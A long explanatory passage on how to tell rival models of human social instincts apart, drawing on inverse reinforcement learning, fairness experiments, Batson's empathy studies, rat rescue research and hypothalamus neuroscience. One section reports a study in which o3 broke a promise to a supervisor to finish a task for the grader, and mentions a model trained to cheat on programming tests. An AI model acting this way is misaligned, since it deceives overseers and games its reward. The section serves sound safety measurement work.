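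The stakes in this example are large and almost exactly balanced. If no reward can be larger than 1, the visit could lose 0.895 points at first and bring 1 point afterwards. The observer would still get the sign of the visit's value wrong, but that value would be only 0.005 points above or below zero. Errors matter more when an action has lasting effects. A partner who stays free forever is worth 10 points at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 9.1 at 0.89.

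Small errors in the observed behavior can be just as harmful. With β = 1, a person who gains 0.004 from helping helps 50.1% of the time, and one who loses 0.004 helps 49.9% of the time. The first is slightly kind and the second slightly spiteful, but they behave nearly the same. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring a minimum reward size doesn't solve this problem. For example, potential shaping can make rewards large without changing what the agent does.

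A wrong estimate of β is harmless by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Discounting is a more serious problem, because estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and many behavioral scientists think people don't discount by a constant factor at all. The calculation also does not reveal when its assumptions are wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of behavior still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own.

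These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced those errors. A more encouraging result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is that if a single reward close to the true one explains a person's behavior in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the person's own behavior does. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but it wouldn't cover someone whose biases change from one situation to another, for instance between acting in public and acting alone.

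People who test specifications of social instincts usually propose a reward rather than infer it from human behavior. They then run it in a simulated learner and compare the learner's behavior with people's. But the learner takes the place of the planner assumed in reward inference, so an error in the learner can make the wrong reward fit best.

### Two models of fairness

Economists have spent decades fitting rival social rewards to human choices. The guilt and envy that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents come from a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In that model, people dislike every gap between their own payoff and someone else's, and mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A year later, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a model in which people care about their own payoff and their share of the total. For a given payoff, they are happiest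 with an equal share.

With two people, your share is exactly half when there is no gap between you, so both models favor equal splits. With three people they can disagree. Suppose you get 10 and the others get 2 and 18. Your share is 10/30, exactly a third, so Bolton and Ockenfels's model makes you as happy as if everyone got 10. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, with a strength of 0.5 for envy and 0.25 for guilt, the unequal split is worth

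10 − 0.5/2 × (18 − 10) − 0.25/2 × (10 − 2) = 7

and the equal split is worth 10.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of the Fairness Models by Bolton and Ockenfels*, most existing experiments could not show which of two fairness models was better, because both predicted the same or very similar results. Researchers had to design new games to tell the models apart.

In *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, Engelmann and Strobel asked students in Berlin to choose how to pay a group of three. In each game below, every option gave the chooser the same middle payoff. Payoffs are in German marks.

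| Game | Payoffs (high, chooser, low) | Predicted by | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (68 students) | 8.2, 5.6, 4.6 | Fehr–Schmidt; largest total; best for the poorest | 84% |
| | 8.8, 5.6, 3.6 | None of these | 10% |
| | 9.4, 5.6, 2.6 | Bolton–Ockenfels | 6% |
| Second (68 students) | 9.4, 6.4, 2.6 | Bolton–Ockenfels; largest total | 40% |
| | 8.4, 6.4, 3.2 | None of these | 24% |
| | 7.4, 6.4, 3.8 | Fehr–Schmidt; best for the poorest | 37% |
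| Third (30 students) | 16, 8, 5 | Largest total; best for the poorest | 70% |
| | 13, 8, 3 | Bolton–Ockenfels | 27% |
| | 10, 8, 1 | Fehr–Schmidt | 3% |

Across the first two games, 82 of the 136 students chose what Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts, and 31 chose what Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that Fehr and Schmidt's model was better. In the third game, that model predicts that people will take 4 marks from the poorest person in order to take 6 from the richest, but only one of 30 students did. In a variant where the best option for the other two people cost the chooser 2 of a possible 9 marks, 23 of 30 students still chose it.

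Engelmann and Strobel found that most of the choices were explained by a third model, in which people care about their own payoff, the group's total and the payoff of the poorest member. Dislike of inequality seemed to matter a great deal when they left concern for the poorest out of their statistical analysis, but its effect disappeared when they included that concern. Fehr and Schmidt's model had done well in the first two games largely because the option it predicted happened to be the best one for the poorest.

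Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005) that Engelmann and Strobel's students studied economics and business, where students learn early that a larger total is desirable. They repeated a game in which the other two players get 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. The chooser always gets 4, the least of the three, so concern for the poorest can't affect the choice. Among economics and business students in Munich, 58% chose the largest total and 28% the most equal split, compared with 25% and 54% among students of other subjects. A later sample in Zurich, which included bank employees without a college education, showed a similar difference. Participants' political views had almost no effect.

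Fehr and colleagues also criticized Engelmann and Strobel's statistical analysis because four of its variables are linearly dependent: total payoff, the chooser's own payoff, and the two kinds of inequality. An analyst has to drop at least one, and this choice can determine which motives appear to matter. The same problem arises when relief and approval always occur together.

The games produced evidence against both models in their original form, but they also make it hard to say which behavior a candidate specification should match. Economics students and law students presumably have the same innate circuits, so the difference between them must come mostly from their training or from who chooses to study economics. A correct specification would fit only one of the groups unless the simulation also reproduced those influences.

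### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1970s about whether people think with mental pictures or with sentence-like descriptions. In experiments by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, people took longer to recognize that two drawings showed the same object when one was rotated further from the other, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. In 1978 John Anderson argued that behavior could not settle the question.

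His reason was that a theory of mental representation makes no predictions without a theory of the processes that use the representation. Suppose one theory says the mind stores a picture X and rotates it with a process T. A rival theory says the mind stores a description f(X), where f is any reversible translation. The rival's process can translate the description back into a picture, apply T, and translate the result into a description again, so both theories predict the same answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner plays the same role as the process here, because a free choice of one hidden part can make up for a wrong choice of the other.

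Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth both published critiques in 1979. Pylyshyn, who opposed the picture theory, objected that a good theory should go through the same steps as the mind, as well as give the same answers. The rival's extra translations should therefore take time and effort. A good theory should also explain many tasks with one fixed set of basic operations, not a new process for each. The rival is also somewhat parasitic, since nobody could have built it without already having the first theory.

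Anderson replied that a theorist who is free to decide how long each operation takes can match response times too. He accepted that physiological evidence might decide the question, and he had never claimed that it was unanswerable.

Pylyshyn's objection works well against rivals invented just to copy another theory, such as the agent that likes failed help. It works less well against the compassion / spite circuit and by-product empathy, because neither is a translation of the other, each has its own motivation, and both can explain many kinds of behavior.

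### What simulated people would have to share with real ones

Even a perfect behavioral match between a candidate and people might not say much about the human circuit, because the simulated agent differs from people in so many other ways. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, discuss this problem for research that uses simulated humans to learn about real ones. They argue that the two have to be sufficiently similar in five respects:

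- their control structures, meaning the mechanisms that decide what to do next
- their environments and how they experience them
- their evolutionary and personal histories
- their social and cultural contexts
- their institutions, such as courts and schools

One example is a 19th-century pocket watch. Anyone who observes it for a few hours can write a short program that moves three hands on a screen at the right speeds. The program matches everything the observer saw, but it doesn't slow down through friction, fail in a strong magnetic field, or stop if nobody winds it for several days. It also doesn't explain how the watch works.

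Researchers would want to know what an agent with a given social-instinct specification does when it gains great power or learns that it is a program. A specification that matches how people behave in ordinary villages may not answer those questions.

The other four conditions are hard to meet too. Psychologists have found that people in large groups are less likely to help in an emergency because each expects someone else to act. A simulation with five agents might miss this effect. Most of the human data also come from Western students, so a candidate that fits the data may fit those students' culture better than it fits human nature. Kugele and colleagues compare simulated humans with laboratory animals. Animals at least share much of our biology, yet fewer than 8% of the cancer treatments that looked promising in animal studies have worked in people.

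Kugele and colleagues conclude that generalizing from virtual humans to real ones is currently indefensible. That may be too strict for a single circuit. Researchers have learned a lot about hunger from mice, even though mice lack human eating customs. They do need a reason to think that whatever the model leaves out doesn't affect the behavior under study. Such a reason is especially hard to find for social instincts, because other people and their customs are a large part of what the circuit responds to. Comparing two simulated candidates avoids most of these problems, as long as nobody treats the result as a fact about people.

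### What many independent matches can establish

Behavioral evidence is still useful. Matching one human average is very weak support for a candidate specification, but a candidate passes a hard test if it correctly predicts many unrelated findings with few adjustable numbers, before anyone has looked at the data.

Suppose researchers start with 1,000 wrong candidates, and each has a 30% chance of matching any one human pattern by luck. If there are ten independent patterns and the candidates have no adjustable numbers, the expected number of wrong candidates that match all ten is

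1,000 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

so a candidate that matches them all is very unlikely to be one of these. Now suppose that each candidate has seven adjustable numbers, and that a researcher can use each number to secure one match. Only three patterns then provide a real test, and about 27 wrong candidates pass.

This is why the timing of a prediction matters. Byrnes fitted his account of people like Phoebe to differences he had already noticed. It would be much better evidence for the compassion / spite circuit if he used measurements of arousal in infancy to predict which children would later care most about admiration, and was right.

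The patterns must also be independent for the candidates in question. If ten studies all take place where relief brings approval, and a sympathy candidate matches the first, a candidate that rewards only approval probably matches all ten, so it doesn't have a separate 30% chance of matching each one. The number of candidates matters too. Sixty possible instincts give about 10¹⁸ combinations, and if each combination had an independent 30% chance of matching each of ten patterns, trillions would match all ten.

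Behavior can eliminate some candidates under a wide range of assumptions about how people choose. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a person who receives 10 either way is indifferent between payoffs of 2, 10 and 18 and three payoffs of 10. A Boltzmann-rational agent with this model would choose each half the time, whatever its β. If 90% of people chose the equal split, no estimate of their error rate could make the model fit, though its supporters could still add a second motive. Experimenters can look for predictions of social-instinct specifications that similarly hold across learners by running each candidate with many different ones. A candidate that fails with all of them is probably wrong, but failure with a single learner may only mean that the candidate needs a better learner.

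Rewards inferred from behavior can be useful even when nobody can be sure they are right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve its routes by 16–24%. The paper also discusses Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been very high for so long that past data couldn't show what a lower tax would do. Economists inferred what car owners wanted and simulated several other tax rates. Their model predicted that a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax would make most Danes better off and reduce pollution.

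The Danish study is more relevant because it made predictions about conditions nobody had observed. It could do so because the economists assumed that people choose rationally and would want the same things from their cars under a different tax. Both assumptions are reasonable for a change in prices. If Denmark lowered the tax, researchers could also check the predictions against what happened.

A specification that passed many such tests would deserve some trust as a prediction of how people behave in similar circumstances. It would also be a better starting point for an AI than one that failed them. But two specifications could both pass and still disagree about what an agent would do if it could copy itself or rewrite other people's desires. Human behavior can't show which is right, because no human has been able to do either.

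## Experiments and measurements that tell the candidates apart

In ordinary life, sympathy and the wish for approval usually motivate the same action. An experimenter can find and create a situation where they motivate different ones. The biophysicist John Platt described the general method in 1964 and called it strong inference. Researchers list the rival hypotheses, then run an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them. They discard the hypotheses that the result rules out, add any new ones it suggests, and repeat.

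### Choosing an experiment

The helping worlds from earlier show how to compare possible experiments. Suppose the candidates are a sympathy reward, an approval reward, an act-based reward, and an equal mixture of sympathy and approval. If all the agents are Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, they help at these rates:

| Situation | Sympathy | Approval | Act-based | Mixture | Expected information per choice |
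|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 0 bits |
| Unseen help | 77% | 35% | 77% | 57% | 0.09 bits |
| Weak help | 40% | 40% | 77% | 40% | 0.08 bits |
| Useless show | 35% | 77% | 77% | 57% | 0.09 bits |

The last column uses a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. If the candidates are equally likely beforehand, observing one choice is expected to yield

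H(average of the four rates) − average of the four values of H

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a choice with probability p. Choosing among four equally likely candidates takes 2 bits, so the experimenter needs at least 22 choices, and in practice many more. No number of choices in the first situation would help.

The best experiment depends on which candidates remain. If only sympathy and the act-based reward are left, further tests of unseen help give no information to separate them, while the useless show gives 0.13 bits per choice. In simulation, an experimenter can use the theorems on several environments to work out which sets of worlds are enough to identify a reward. With people, the choice of experiment also depends on cost, ethics, and whether participants believe what the experimenter tells them.

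Each candidate must also make a definite prediction. If the compassion/spite circuit allows any rate of unseen help from 35% to 77%, depending on upbringing, no result in that range counts against it.

### Easy and difficult escape

Starting in 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues used this method to test two explanations of why people help a suffering stranger. One is that they want the stranger's suffering to end. The other is that watching it upsets them, and they want to stop feeling upset. Both motives lead to helping when the witness has to stay, but someone who only wants to feel better should leave if leaving is easier than helping.

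The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the first experiment. Students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, getting electric shocks at random intervals while working on a task. Elaine was an accomplice, and the broadcast was a recording. After two trials she said a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

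Some observers knew that if they refused to take the shocks, they would have to watch eight more trials, while others could leave at once. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each observer a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests, with answers either very similar to the observer's own or very different. The table gives the share who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
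|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Observers with little empathy mostly left when they could. Those with high empathy helped whether or not they could leave, as one would expect if they wanted Elaine's suffering to end.

Each condition had only 11 students. For those with high empathy, the 95% interval for the effect of easy escape runs from roughly 20 percentage points less helping to almost 40 points more, so this experiment alone can't rule out a moderate wish to escape. But Batson's team found the same pattern with another kind of need and another way to vary escape. The exception was when the helper would face the most painful of four shock levels. Even people who reported considerable empathy then tended to leave when they could. The researchers had expected this, because someone can sincerely want to help and want even more to avoid severe pain.

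Byrnes's comparison with litter also fits this exception. A person might pick up one piece of litter in a park but would walk away from a dumpster's worth of trash. Similarly, mild distress at another's suffering may lead to helping, while overwhelming distress leads people to shut the sufferer out.

Leaving the room may not stop someone from thinking about Elaine. If empathic people expect the memory to trouble them, helping is the only way to feel better, and both explanations predict the same result. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could put the victim out of mind. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants expected to forget easily.

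These experiments concern what people want, whereas a social-instinct specification describes what rewards them. In Byrnes's theory, a person who has often found a friend's relief rewarding comes to want such relief for its own sake, and would then help even if escape were easy. The results therefore count against the idea that people have learned only to end their own distress, but not against a circuit that makes another's misery unpleasant, because people could also have learned to care through that circuit.

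### Approval, guilt and relief

Other experiments from the same program come closer to separating sympathy reward from approval reward. Batson (1991) reviews two studies in which Fultz and colleagues gave female students a chance to help a lonely young woman. In one condition, both the experimenter and the woman would know if a student refused. In the other, the information about the woman and the opportunity to help came from two unrelated sources, so the student could believe that nobody would know. In both studies, students who felt more empathy helped more even when a refusal would stay secret.

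This makes actual approval unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it doesn't rule out Byrnes's version of approval reward, in which merely imagining someone's thanks can be rewarding.

Guilt is harder to remove because people can still feel it after they leave. One of Batson's solutions was to give them an excuse for not helping. Students could volunteer to take a peer's shocks, but they then had to pass a qualifying test. Some heard that most students passed, others that most failed. With the harder standard, someone who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then fail on purpose. Students with low empathy did worse on the test when the standard was hard, while those with high empathy did better.

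Another experiment tests act-based rewards. Students expected to be able to spare someone electric shocks, but some then learned that they wouldn't have the opportunity. Some of these students also learned that the shocks had been canceled by chance. Among students with high empathy, mood improved about as much when chance removed the threat as when they removed it themselves. Sympathy reward predicts this result. An act-based reward or a wish for credit does not, because losing the opportunity to help should then have disappointed them.

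Batson's team also tried to measure what was on people's minds. While students decided whether to help a young woman who had lost her parents, they named the ink colors of printed words. People take longer to do this when a word relates to something they are thinking about. Among students with high empathy, helping was associated with slower responses to words about the victim, such as "loss" and "needy", but not to words about reward, such as "praise", or about punishment, such as "guilt". Response time is still a measure of behavior, but it gives some evidence about which goal was active.

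Even when an experiment keeps participants' choices secret, empathic people might still help for a selfish reason. Many people believe in a God who sees everything and rewards or punishes them for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has systematically tested whether this belief explains why empathic people help. Cannell anticipated the same problem for simulated agents. An experimenter could ask participants about their beliefs and compare believers with atheists, though these groups differ in other ways too.

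### Helping someone who feels like oneself

In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues proposed that Batson's findings arise because whatever makes people feel empathy also makes them see more of themselves in the other person. On this account, helping is partly a way to help oneself, and empathic concern is mainly a signal of this "oneness".

In the first of three studies, 90 students each imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member had just been evicted. They chose how much they would help, from doing nothing through increasingly demanding options such as driving the person around to look at apartments. They also rated their empathic concern, distress and sadness. To measure oneness, they picked one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and rated how readily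 they would use the word "we". Across all three studies, empathic concern no longer predicted helping once the analysis controlled for oneness.

This objection applies to the experiment with Elaine. A questionnaire that makes her seem similar to the observer may raise both empathy and oneness, so the experiment couldn't separate them. Cialdini and colleagues cite evidence that asking people to take someone's perspective, another common way to raise empathy, also increases the overlap.

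Critics have objected to Batson's strategy of excluding selfish motives one at a time. For example, suppose a person loses 0.3 points by helping but gains 0.4 from approval and 0.4 from relief from guilt. If these are the person's only motives, helping still brings a net gain of 0.1 when an experimenter removes either one. Separate experiments would therefore make each motive look unnecessary, even though the person would stop helping if both were removed at once.

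Batson and colleagues replied the same year. They pointed out methodological problems and ran two experiments designed to avoid them, in which empathy clearly did affect helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the philosophical objection that helping would be selfish only if the helper believed that she and the victim were literally one person. Overlapping circles don't measure that belief, and anyone who held it would seem delusional.

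The philosophical objection counters the charge of selfishness but is less useful for identifying the mechanism behind the behavior. Oneness resembles Millidge's by-product empathy, which needs only similar mental descriptions of oneself and others, not a belief that two people are one. To separate it from the compassion / spite circuit, an experimenter would have to vary similarity and importance independently.

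The basic link between empathy and helping looks solid. McAuliffe and colleagues found clear support for it in a preregistered 2018 study of 680 online participants, but this replication doesn't explain why the link exists.

### Rats that free trapped companions

Animal experiments allow more control over upbringing and experience. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. The free rat circled the tube, dug at it and bit it. After several sessions it learned to open the door, and from then on usually opened it quickly. Rats didn't reliably open tubes that were empty or held a toy. When a second tube contained chocolate, the free rats typically opened both tubes and left some chocolate for their companion.

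Bartal and colleagues attributed the rats' behavior to empathy, but behavior that looks like a rescue can have a simpler cause. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behavior in ants, notes that the rats' digging and biting were strikingly similar to what ants do for trapped nestmates. Jaques and colleagues' simulated agents also freed a partner from a box, though they were rewarded for influencing others.

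Alan Silberberg and colleagues suggested in 2014 that the free rat simply wants company. Bartal's team had tried to rule this out by letting the trapped rat out into a separate space, and free rats had continued to open the door. But Silberberg's group found that this result depended on the rats' earlier experience and did not hold for rats new to the task. A rat that has already learned to open the door for company may keep opening it for a while after this no longer brings company. In the earlier example of a fading desire, an agent helped 11 more times after its reward had disappeared.

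*No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* questions whether trapped rats are distressed, and therefore whether other rats free them in response to their distress. In its experiments, rats and hamsters showed no sign that confinement upset them and may even have found entering the tube rewarding. In an earlier study, rats that had been confined learned to press a bar to get back into the same tube.

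There is also substantial evidence on the other side. According to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, rats release partners even when the experimenter prevents contact, and only when the partners are stressed. They also free partners less often after taking an anti-anxiety drug. The drug may dull their response to the partner's distress, though it might also change how much they want company.

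In 2020, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel ran an experiment without the tube or the reunion. Their rats could pull a chain to release a companion from a pool of water, and they learned to do so even when the companion was released into a separate compartment. This is better evidence that the rescuers were responding to distress, because rats clearly dislike being stuck in water and the rescuers got no contact with the companion.

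Other results suggest that several motives are involved. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open a tube's door and measured how quickly they opened it when the tube was empty. The rats opened it sooner and more often when it held a cagemate, so habit didn't fully explain the door-opening. But in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had repeatedly freed a companion went on opening the tube when it was empty, which looks more like a learned liking for the act.

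A single experiment could vary distress, contact and experience. Among rats that had never opened a door, some would have a calm trapped companion that would stay within reach when freed, and others a distressed one that would go elsewhere. If rats want only company, they should free the first and ignore the second. *Animal empathy reconsidered*, a review from June 2026, still treats the choice between empathy and a desire for contact as unresolved. Even if the results favor empathy, a reward for happy squeaks or for an end to distress calls would predict most of the same rescues as the compassion / spite circuit. The predictions would differ if the experimenter played recorded calls or muffled real ones.

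### Giving copies of an agent opposite beliefs

Researchers who study AI models can change a model's beliefs directly instead of building a new situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study of OpenAI's o3 described earlier, which tested whether a model sides with its developers and users or with the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

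The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that described the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because models may recognize the test and choose whatever answer looks good. The documents never described how AI models respond to the preference, because the model might have copied those responses.

The first version of the experiment changed one belief at a time, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that European law favored a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that learns what the grader wants may conclude that users want the same thing, so its behavior doesn't show whom it is trying to please.

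The solution was to train two copies with opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader wants feature f and that the developer wants its opposite. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy

and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Some side effects cancel out. For instance, documents about honesty may make every model more honest, but that alone wouldn't create a gap.

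In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points.

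*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports a check on models with known motives. The researchers trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, because the original model already leaned toward the grader. That may be right, but it would also mean that the method can miss a motive that training has only weakly instilled.

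Another check used a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap on one coding-style feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A finding of no gap is harder to interpret, because the model may not be seeking reward, or it may not have recalled what it learned from the documents.

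### The same method with simulated agents

An experimenter could apply this to rival social instincts. One copy of an agent would come to expect that help brings relief 90% of the time and approval 10% of the time. The other would expect the reverse. With the same rewards and the same β as before, the agents would help at these rates:

| Agent | Expects relief, little approval | Expects approval, little relief | Gap |
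|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 77% | 40% | +37 points |
| Approval | 40% | 77% | −37 points |
| Act-based | 77% | 77% | 0 |
| Half sympathy, half approval | 60% | 60% | 0 |

An agent that learns only that nobody will notice its help may also infer that such help doesn't work, as the people in an earlier example did, so here the experimenter sets both expectations. But the last two agents show that a gap of zero isn't enough to identify an act-based reward. The experimenter also has to look at how often each agent helps, or vary relief and approval separately.

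Simulation makes some parts of the method easier. The experimenter wrote the circuits and can therefore check whether the test recovers them across many upbringings before trusting it on an unfamiliar agent. If the agent has a separate model of the world, the experimenter may also be able to edit one expectation instead of retraining the whole network.

The test still measures what the agent has learned to want. As in the example of the fading desire, an agent that values helping for its own sake won't respond to the new expectations until it has learned from consequences that match them. An agent could also notice that someone had altered its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign that their models noticed, but they worry that more capable models will.

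### Identical rhythms and hidden differences

Examining a brain directly can distinguish candidates that no practical behavioral test could. But studies of small nervous systems show that an individual's circuit may be hard to infer even from detailed recordings of its activity.

Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) studied a circuit of neurons that fires in a regular three-part rhythm to move part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. They built a three-cell model and simulated more than 20 million versions, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. About a fifth produced a similar rhythm, and roughly 450,000 matched recordings from real lobsters on every feature the researchers checked, such as the length of the cycle and the timing of each cell's bursts. Some of these had almost identical rhythms although their connections differed greatly in strength.

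All 20 million versions had the same wiring diagram and differed only in their numbers. A social-instinct specification also contains numbers, such as how strongly arousal scales a reward. The stomach model suggests there may be no single correct set of these numbers, because healthy animals could reach the same behavior with different sets.

Such differences can matter when part of the system is damaged. Akira Sakurai, Arianna Tamvacakis and Paul Katz (2014) studied the sea slug *Tritonia*, which escapes from predators by swimming. The strength of one connection in its swimming circuit varied between animals but made no difference to how they normally swam. When the researchers cut a nerve pathway between the two sides of the brain, some animals swam much worse and others hardly changed, and the strength of the circuit connection predicted how badly each was impaired. To test whether the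 connection was the cause, they artificially strengthened or weakened it, which left normal swimming activity unchanged but altered the effect of the injury.

An experimenter can apply this idea to simulated agents that behave alike by damaging the same part of each and comparing the results. This could distinguish a design with one circuit for both sympathy and approval from a design with a separate circuit for each. But the slugs responded differently to the same injury even though they all had the same type of circuit, so the experimenter would need to damage many agents of each design, with different numerical settings, before attributing a difference to the design.

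### Finding the neurons

Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit requires a group of neurons for its "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he has no particular insight into where they are, but his first guess is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, since many of them are involved in social behavior. He suggests first finding one of the innate detectors that should feed into the flag, such as the face detector. Researchers could then trace which groups of neurons it connects to and study each in turn.

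The first step is also uncertain, because Byrnes thinks the visual detectors are probably in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that processes vision, but says they may be partly or entirely in a neighboring area. A detector also has many targets, including those that turn the eyes toward a face. The flag should respond to a face, voice, smell or touch, and should sometimes turn on when the animal is alone and apparently remembering a companion. If artificially activating it changed how an animal reacted to a companion's feelings but not how it reacted to food, that would be much better evidence than the connection alone.

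Less is known about the friend-or-enemy parameter. Byrnes knows of no research that has identified its neurons, and thinks they are probably among hundreds of small hypothalamic groups that nobody has studied. He guesses that one group is for "friend", another is for "enemy", and each inhibits the other. Hunger works this way, with one group of neurons active in hungry animals and another in full ones. If so, a person can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, but can't fully do both at once. Recordings could test this, because if liking and disliking had independent scores, both could be high at the same time.

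Recent work on mice has found social circuits in the hypothalamus, though not the ones discussed here. Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues (2025) identified two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, in the region Byrnes guessed. One group is active while a mouse is isolated and drives it to seek company. The other is active when the mouse rejoins others, and it reduces the need for company. Satisfying that need required touch, not just the sight or smell of another mouse.

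Neither group behaves like Byrnes's flag, because the first is active when no companion is there and the second seems to signal that a need for contact has been met. They could still help with the dispute over why rats free their companions. If researchers found the same neurons in rats and silenced those that drive the search for company, a rat that wanted only contact should stop freeing its companion, while one that responded to distress should continue.

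A second study from 2025, by Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues, describes behavior closer to compassion. Mice that met an unconscious partner sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue, which helped clear its airway and speed its recovery. They did this more for a familiar partner and stopped once the partner moved again. Neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone oxytocin responded differently to unconscious and active partners, and the behavior depended on these neurons.

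A part of the Steering Subsystem is necessary for a mouse to do what looks like rescuing an unconscious companion, but this doesn't show what the mouse wants. A mouse that cared about its companion and one that only wanted an active companion would both stop when the companion woke up. The neurons may also be responding to an unusual lack of movement, without detecting what the companion feels.

### What recordings leave open

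When silencing neurons stops a behavior, the animal may no longer notice its companion, care about it, feel aroused enough to act, or remember what to do. Researchers can narrow down these explanations by testing whether the animal still recognizes the companion and still works for food.

Recordings of reward signals can also be ambiguous. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal how much better or worse things are going than expected. The usual formula for this prediction error is

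δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) is the value the agent expects from its current situation, and V(s′) is the value it expects from the next. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and changes V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). When these changes go into the formula, all the terms with Φ cancel and δ stays the same.

In the gate world, one agent gets 1 point for each step its partner is free, and the other gets 9 points at the rescue and nothing afterward. Once both have learned, a successful push produces a prediction error of about 0.66 in each, and a failed push produces about −2.6. A researcher who recorded only dopamine prediction errors couldn't tell whether the circuit responds to the partner's condition or to a change in it. The difference appears in the reward, r, before the brain subtracts the reward it expected, so the researcher would have to record from the neurons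 that supply r.

Applying results from rodents to people adds uncertainty. Mammals share much of the hypothalamus's basic organization, and evolution often keeps old circuits. But mice recognize one another largely by smell, while people rely much more on faces and voices, so even the same flag would have different inputs. The motives for helping might also differ, with rats helping because they like a certain squeak and people helping because of something closer to Byrnes's circuit. Byrnes says the human version of these neurons may or may not match the rodent one.

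Researchers can't silence chosen cell types in healthy volunteers. Brain scanners usually average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so they would blend the signals from neighboring groups for "friend" and "enemy". Donated brain tissue can show whether people have cell types similar to those in mice, but not what the cells do during a conversation.

Rodent results can still improve experiments on people. Byrnes's account of approval reward suggests that the neurons in mice would respond more strongly to a companion that is paying attention to the mouse. If they do, researchers could predict how eye contact should change a person's arousal and later willingness to help. They could then choose a version of the experiment where by-product empathy predicts no such change.
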